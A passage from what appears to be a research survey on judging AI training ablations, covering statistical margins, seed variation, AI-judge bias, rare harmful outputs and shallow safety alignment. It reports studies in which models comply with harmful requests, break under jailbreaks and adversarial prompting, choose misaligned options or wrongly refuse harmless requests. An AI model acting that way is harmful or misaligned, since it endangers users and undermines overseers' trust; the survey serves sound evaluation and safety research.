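The document-trained model's lead over the other model fell from 36.4 points to 0.5. About two thirds of the drop came from the document-trained model getting worse, so overwriting can explain only that part. The rest came from the other model improving, although the later instructions had nothing to do with animals. The initial comparison also favoured the document-trained model, which had learned from about 27 times as many relevant tokens.

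Brazilek and Tidmarsh contrast this with Tice's finding that the effect of aligned documents survived post-training, and suggest that the order of training may explain the difference. Tice's models were trained on the documents before they were trained to be assistants, while Brazilek and Tidmarsh's model was already an assistant. The amount of data also differed. Tice's models were trained on billions of tokens of aligned documents when these ran throughout pretraining, and about 500 million when they came only at the end. When the documents came only at the end, the base model chose the misaligned option 0.9% of the time, but post-training raised this to 14.4% with the plain prompt. Ordinary post-training had therefore undone some of the documents' effect, although the model still did far better than one trained without them.

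## Could a small effect be a failure of measurement?

Tice and colleagues trained a model on each of their pretraining mixtures only once, as most teams do, so chance could explain some of the interactions in the previous section. The same doubt applies to small effects from removing an ingredient. If a benchmark score drops by one point, the ingredient may do little. But the benchmark may also have been too noisy to detect a larger loss, or the removal may have harmed something the benchmark didn't measure.

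### The margin on a typical comparison

Suppose two models each answer 500 independent questions and get about 80% right. The standard error of each score, which measures how far it would typically move with a different sample of questions, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{500}} \approx 1.8 \text{ points.}$$

The standard error of the difference between the two scores is $\sqrt2$ times that of a single score, or 2.5 points, so the 95% margin is about 5 points. If removing an ingredient lowered the score from 80% to 79%, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 4. A loss would have to be about 7 points for a test of this size to detect it four times out of five. An interaction combines four scores, so its 95% margin is also about 7 points.

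MATH-500 has 500 questions, but other tests are much smaller. AIME 2024 has 30, so R1-Zero's 3.9-point lead over the version with SFT is little more than one problem. A 2020 study found that standard test sets for language tasks are too small to detect many of the effects that papers report. That finding prompted *evalci* (2026), a program that calculates how many questions a comparison needs.

Researchers can narrow the margin by giving both models the same questions and comparing the answers one by one. As *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains, questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, carry no information about which model is better. The smallest difference that a test would detect 80% of the time is about

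$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{p}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of questions and $p$ is the share that exactly one of the models gets right. Two unrelated models that each score 80% would disagree in this way on 32% of questions, which gives 7 points again. If they disagree on only 10%, the test can detect a difference of 4 points.

Asking each question several times also helps, because a model's answers vary between attempts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions. For models that score about 50%, a difference must reach 11 points to be statistically significant in an unpaired comparison and 8 points in a paired one. With pairing and averaging over repeated answers, 2 to 4 points can be enough. If a paper publishes only overall scores, its readers can make only the unpaired comparison, which requires the largest difference.

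### Variation between training runs

Training adds variation that more test questions cannot reduce. Every run depends on a random seed, which sets things like the order of the training examples, and a different seed produces a somewhat different model. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. The resulting models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was more than twice the 3.4-point margin due to the choice of questions. It was also larger than every difference between recipes they had measured, and they had already built five new datasets in response to such differences.

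If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, detecting an effect of size $\Delta$ nine times out of ten takes about

$$2\left(\frac{3.24\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs of each recipe. For Kirouane and Petrocheilos, that meant about 11 runs to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points. Removing DPO from Olmo 3 lowered its average score by 2.2 points. Even if repeated runs of Olmo 3 varied by only one point, the team would have needed about five runs of each version to detect an effect of that size reliably.

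An overall score can hide some of this variation. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, reports two runs of a preference-training method that used the same starting model and data. They scored 47.8% and 50.3% overall, but 35.0% and 41.5% on one group of 200 questions.

Safety scores vary too. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models five times on the same harmless data. In the most extreme case, a model complied with 73% or 82% of harmful requests, depending on the seed.

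The largest study of this kind so far appeared in October 2026. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, started with 25 sets of pretraining data and three 1-billion-parameter base models for each, which differed only in their seed. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, which made 150 models. They then measured how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 adversarial prompts, and how closely these failure rates agreed between models:

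| Pair of models | Correlation of failure rates |
|---|---|
| Same base model, different post-training seed | 0.984 |
| Same pretraining data, different pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| Different pretraining data and seed | 0.779 |

The prompts a model failed on therefore depended much more on its pretraining run than on the data. The data had more influence on how often a model failed, explaining 49% of the variation in overall failure rates, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the post-training seed.

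A single model's failure rate estimates the average for its pretraining data with a standard error of 3.44 points. When two datasets are compared using one model each, the 95% margin of error on the difference is therefore about 9.5 points. Such comparisons put the datasets in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the averages of all six models. The models are small, and nobody has repeated the experiment at the size of a commercial assistant.

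These results suggest that a team testing a post-training ingredient can repeat only the post-training on one base model, although its conclusion will then apply only to that base model. A team that changes the pretraining data needs several pretraining runs. Krishnamachari recommends at least ten seeds for each version. At the $35,000 that Tice and colleagues paid for each model, ten runs of each of their four mixtures would cost $1.4 million.

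### Showing that an effect is small

A statistically insignificant difference doesn't show that two recipes are equally good, because a test with too few questions can miss a real difference. Krishnamachari recommends an equivalence test, in which researchers first choose the largest difference that would not matter, then check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that bound. If only a loss matters, they need to check only that end of the interval.

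Suppose a developer will accept a difference of up to 2 points. If two models each score 80% on 500 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −5 to 5 points, so the result doesn't rule out an unacceptable difference. Even with tied scores, ruling one out would take about 3,100 questions in an unpaired comparison, or about 1,000 in a paired one if only one model was right on 10% of them. Variation between training runs would raise both figures.

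Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calculated bounds like this for alignment tests. One test used 35 harmful requests and could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points, depending on the models compared. Another, which measured whether a model would turn down resources or access that its task didn't require, was more precise, with 30 questions in six wordings each.

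Kaplan used the second test on two copies of Qwen3.5-9B, one fine-tuned on correct medical advice and the other on advice that was 75% subtly harmful. When the models reasoned before answering, their scores were equivalent to within 3 points. Without reasoning, the copy trained on harmful advice gave the aligned answer 30 points less often. Reasoning also pushed both models close to the maximum score, but a ceiling effect could not account for a gap that large. The equivalence result was sound, but it applied only to models that reason first, and many operators turn reasoning off to save time and money.

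### Losses that averages leave out

An average can also hide a loss. If one of ten benchmarks measures safety, a 20-point fall on it lowers the average by only 2 points. An ablation that measures only accuracy can miss an effect altogether. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's study, the purpose of fine-tuning was to make the models reason in the language of the question. The starting models never reasoned in Greek in 1,000 attempts, while the released versions reasoned in the question's language about 98% of the time. Accuracy did not reflect this change, as the best of 15 fine-tuned versions scored 76.5, slightly below the starting model's 77.2.

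Rare failures are even harder to measure. If a model gives no harmful answers to 500 requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 6,000 harmful answers per million similar requests. Comparing two low failure rates takes even more data. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing 0.4% from 0.9% requires about 4,000 independent replies from each model. An ablation could more than double the number of harmful answers without a typical safety test detecting it.

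Most tests also take only one answer to each request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave models 313 harmful requests and then repeated each request 10,000 times:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
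| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama and Qwen tie in the ordinary test but differ by 10 points in the longer one. The last column does not mean that Llama's answers are usually harmful, because a request that draws a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries has a 63% chance of being counted. The figures also depend heavily on the AI judge, since even one false alarm per 10,000 answers would inflate them. Still, a company that serves millions of people will encounter failures this rare. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small test to predict such failures across up to about a thousand times as many requests as they tested.

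### Judges that reward style

AI judges produce many of the chat scores in ablation studies. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, a judge's preference for headings, lists and other formatting can outweigh the content of an answer. Judges may also favour answers written in a style like their own. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that style bias varies widely, from 0.10 to 0.76 on its measure.

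This bias favors light tuning, because a good style is the easiest part of an assistant to copy. Suppose a judge gives style 80% of the weight and substance 20%. A fully trained model scores 90 for style and 70 for substance, while a lightly tuned one scores 90 and 40. Their overall scores are 86 and 80, so a 30-point gap in substance becomes a 6-point gap overall. Methods such as LIMA and URIAL, which give a base model an assistant's style, could benefit from this bias.

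Kaplan argues that a judge's errors matter less in comparisons, since they cancel if they affect both models equally. Chang and colleagues' study partly supports this. Their judge missed many refusals and put the average failure rate at 52.8%, while a check against human labels put it at 27.8%. Yet human labels for four of the models confirmed that those with the same base model failed on more similar sets of prompts. But in an ablation of SFT or preference data, the errors may not affect both models equally, because removing either one changes a model's style.

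Length bias may be smaller in safety tests. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that answer length had little effect on AI judges' safety verdicts, although other superficial features could distort them.

### Refusals from a model that writes badly

A model can also pass a safety test because it is incompetent. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 harmful requests in Hausa, a West African language. They call it their base model, although it had already been through post-training. It refused every request, but an AI judge rated 96.2% of the refusals as low quality, and the model often failed to engage with the Hausa text. It scored 25.6% for helpfulness on harmless requests. The researchers conclude that it seemed safe largely because it wrote Hausa badly.

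They then trained it further with SFT and DPO on Hausa safety data. All four resulting versions also refused every harmful request, so by that measure the extra training was dispensable. The effects were large on other measures. In the better of the two SFT versions, 45% of refusals were of high or medium quality, compared with about 4% in the starting model. DPO then lowered this to about 5%, but cut wrongful refusals of harmless requests from 24.5% to 11.0%.

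The study does not show that the starting model would have helped with harmful requests if it had known Hausa better. The SFT versions wrote better Hausa and still refused, but they had been trained to refuse. The refusal rate alone cannot show whether poor Hausa kept the starting model from helping, and the same problem could affect any ablation that makes a model less capable.

### Safety in the first few tokens

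Two competent models can also look equally safe on ordinary prompts but behave very differently under attack. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave an early explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B and found that safety training had mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of a response. The two versions were much more alike on later tokens.

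If so, a base model might only need the right opening. Qi and colleagues made the base models begin their answers to 330 harmful requests with a short refusal and let them write the rest. The table shows the share of harmful answers with the most effective opening:

| Model | Base model | Base model beginning with a refusal | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Gemma 7B | 85.4% | 1.0% | 2.1% |

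Other refusals worked less well, leaving 2.7% to 16.4% of answers harmful. Even so, on ordinary requests, a few words provided most of the protection that safety training does, which fits the later finding that Olmo's safety depends on how it starts a response. Under adversarial conditions, however, the chat versions' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to more than half.

A small calculation shows how a normal test could miss this weakness. Let $q$ be the probability that a model begins with a refusal, and $s$ the probability that it still ends up declining if it doesn't. The probability of a harmful answer is then

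$$(1-q)(1-s).$$

Suppose two models both begin with a refusal 99.5% of the time ($q$), but $s$ is 90% for one and 10% for the other. Their failure rates are 0.05% and 0.45%, so 500 requests would produce about 0.25 and 2.25 harmful answers on average, too few to tell the models apart. If adversarial pressure lowers $q$ to 50% for both, their failure rates become 5% and 45%. An ablation that removed the training behind $s$ would therefore seem to have little effect unless the evaluation included adversarial pressure.

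*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes this limit, which safety training often has, to a training signal that is strong for the first tokens and weak for later ones. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives a similar result mathematically for SFT and DPO.

The limit is not inevitable, though. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model internally assesses whether its response is safe as it writes, and that developers can use this to bring back a refusal partway through. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), Xie, Zhang and colleagues used deeper safety training to reduce the success of attacks by about 95% across four model families. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), training a model to reason about safety changed its probabilities throughout its responses to harmful requests. Qi and colleagues' results therefore describe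 typical models of 2024, and researchers need to test newer ones separately.

### What an ablation must report

Before anyone reads a small effect as a sign that an ingredient is dispensable, the ablation should report:

- the confidence interval for the difference, from a paired comparison, and an equivalence bound that the researchers chose in advance;
- the number of training runs for each version and the spread between them, including separate pretraining runs if the pretraining data changed;
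- separate scores for each benchmark, with at least one that measures what the ingredient is meant to do and leaves room for improvement;
- failure rates under adversarial pressure and in every mode that users can choose, with enough answers to detect rare failures;
- the quality of refusals, the model's answers to harmless requests, and a check of any AI judge against people or known answers;
- the ingredient's solo effect, to rule out redundancy.
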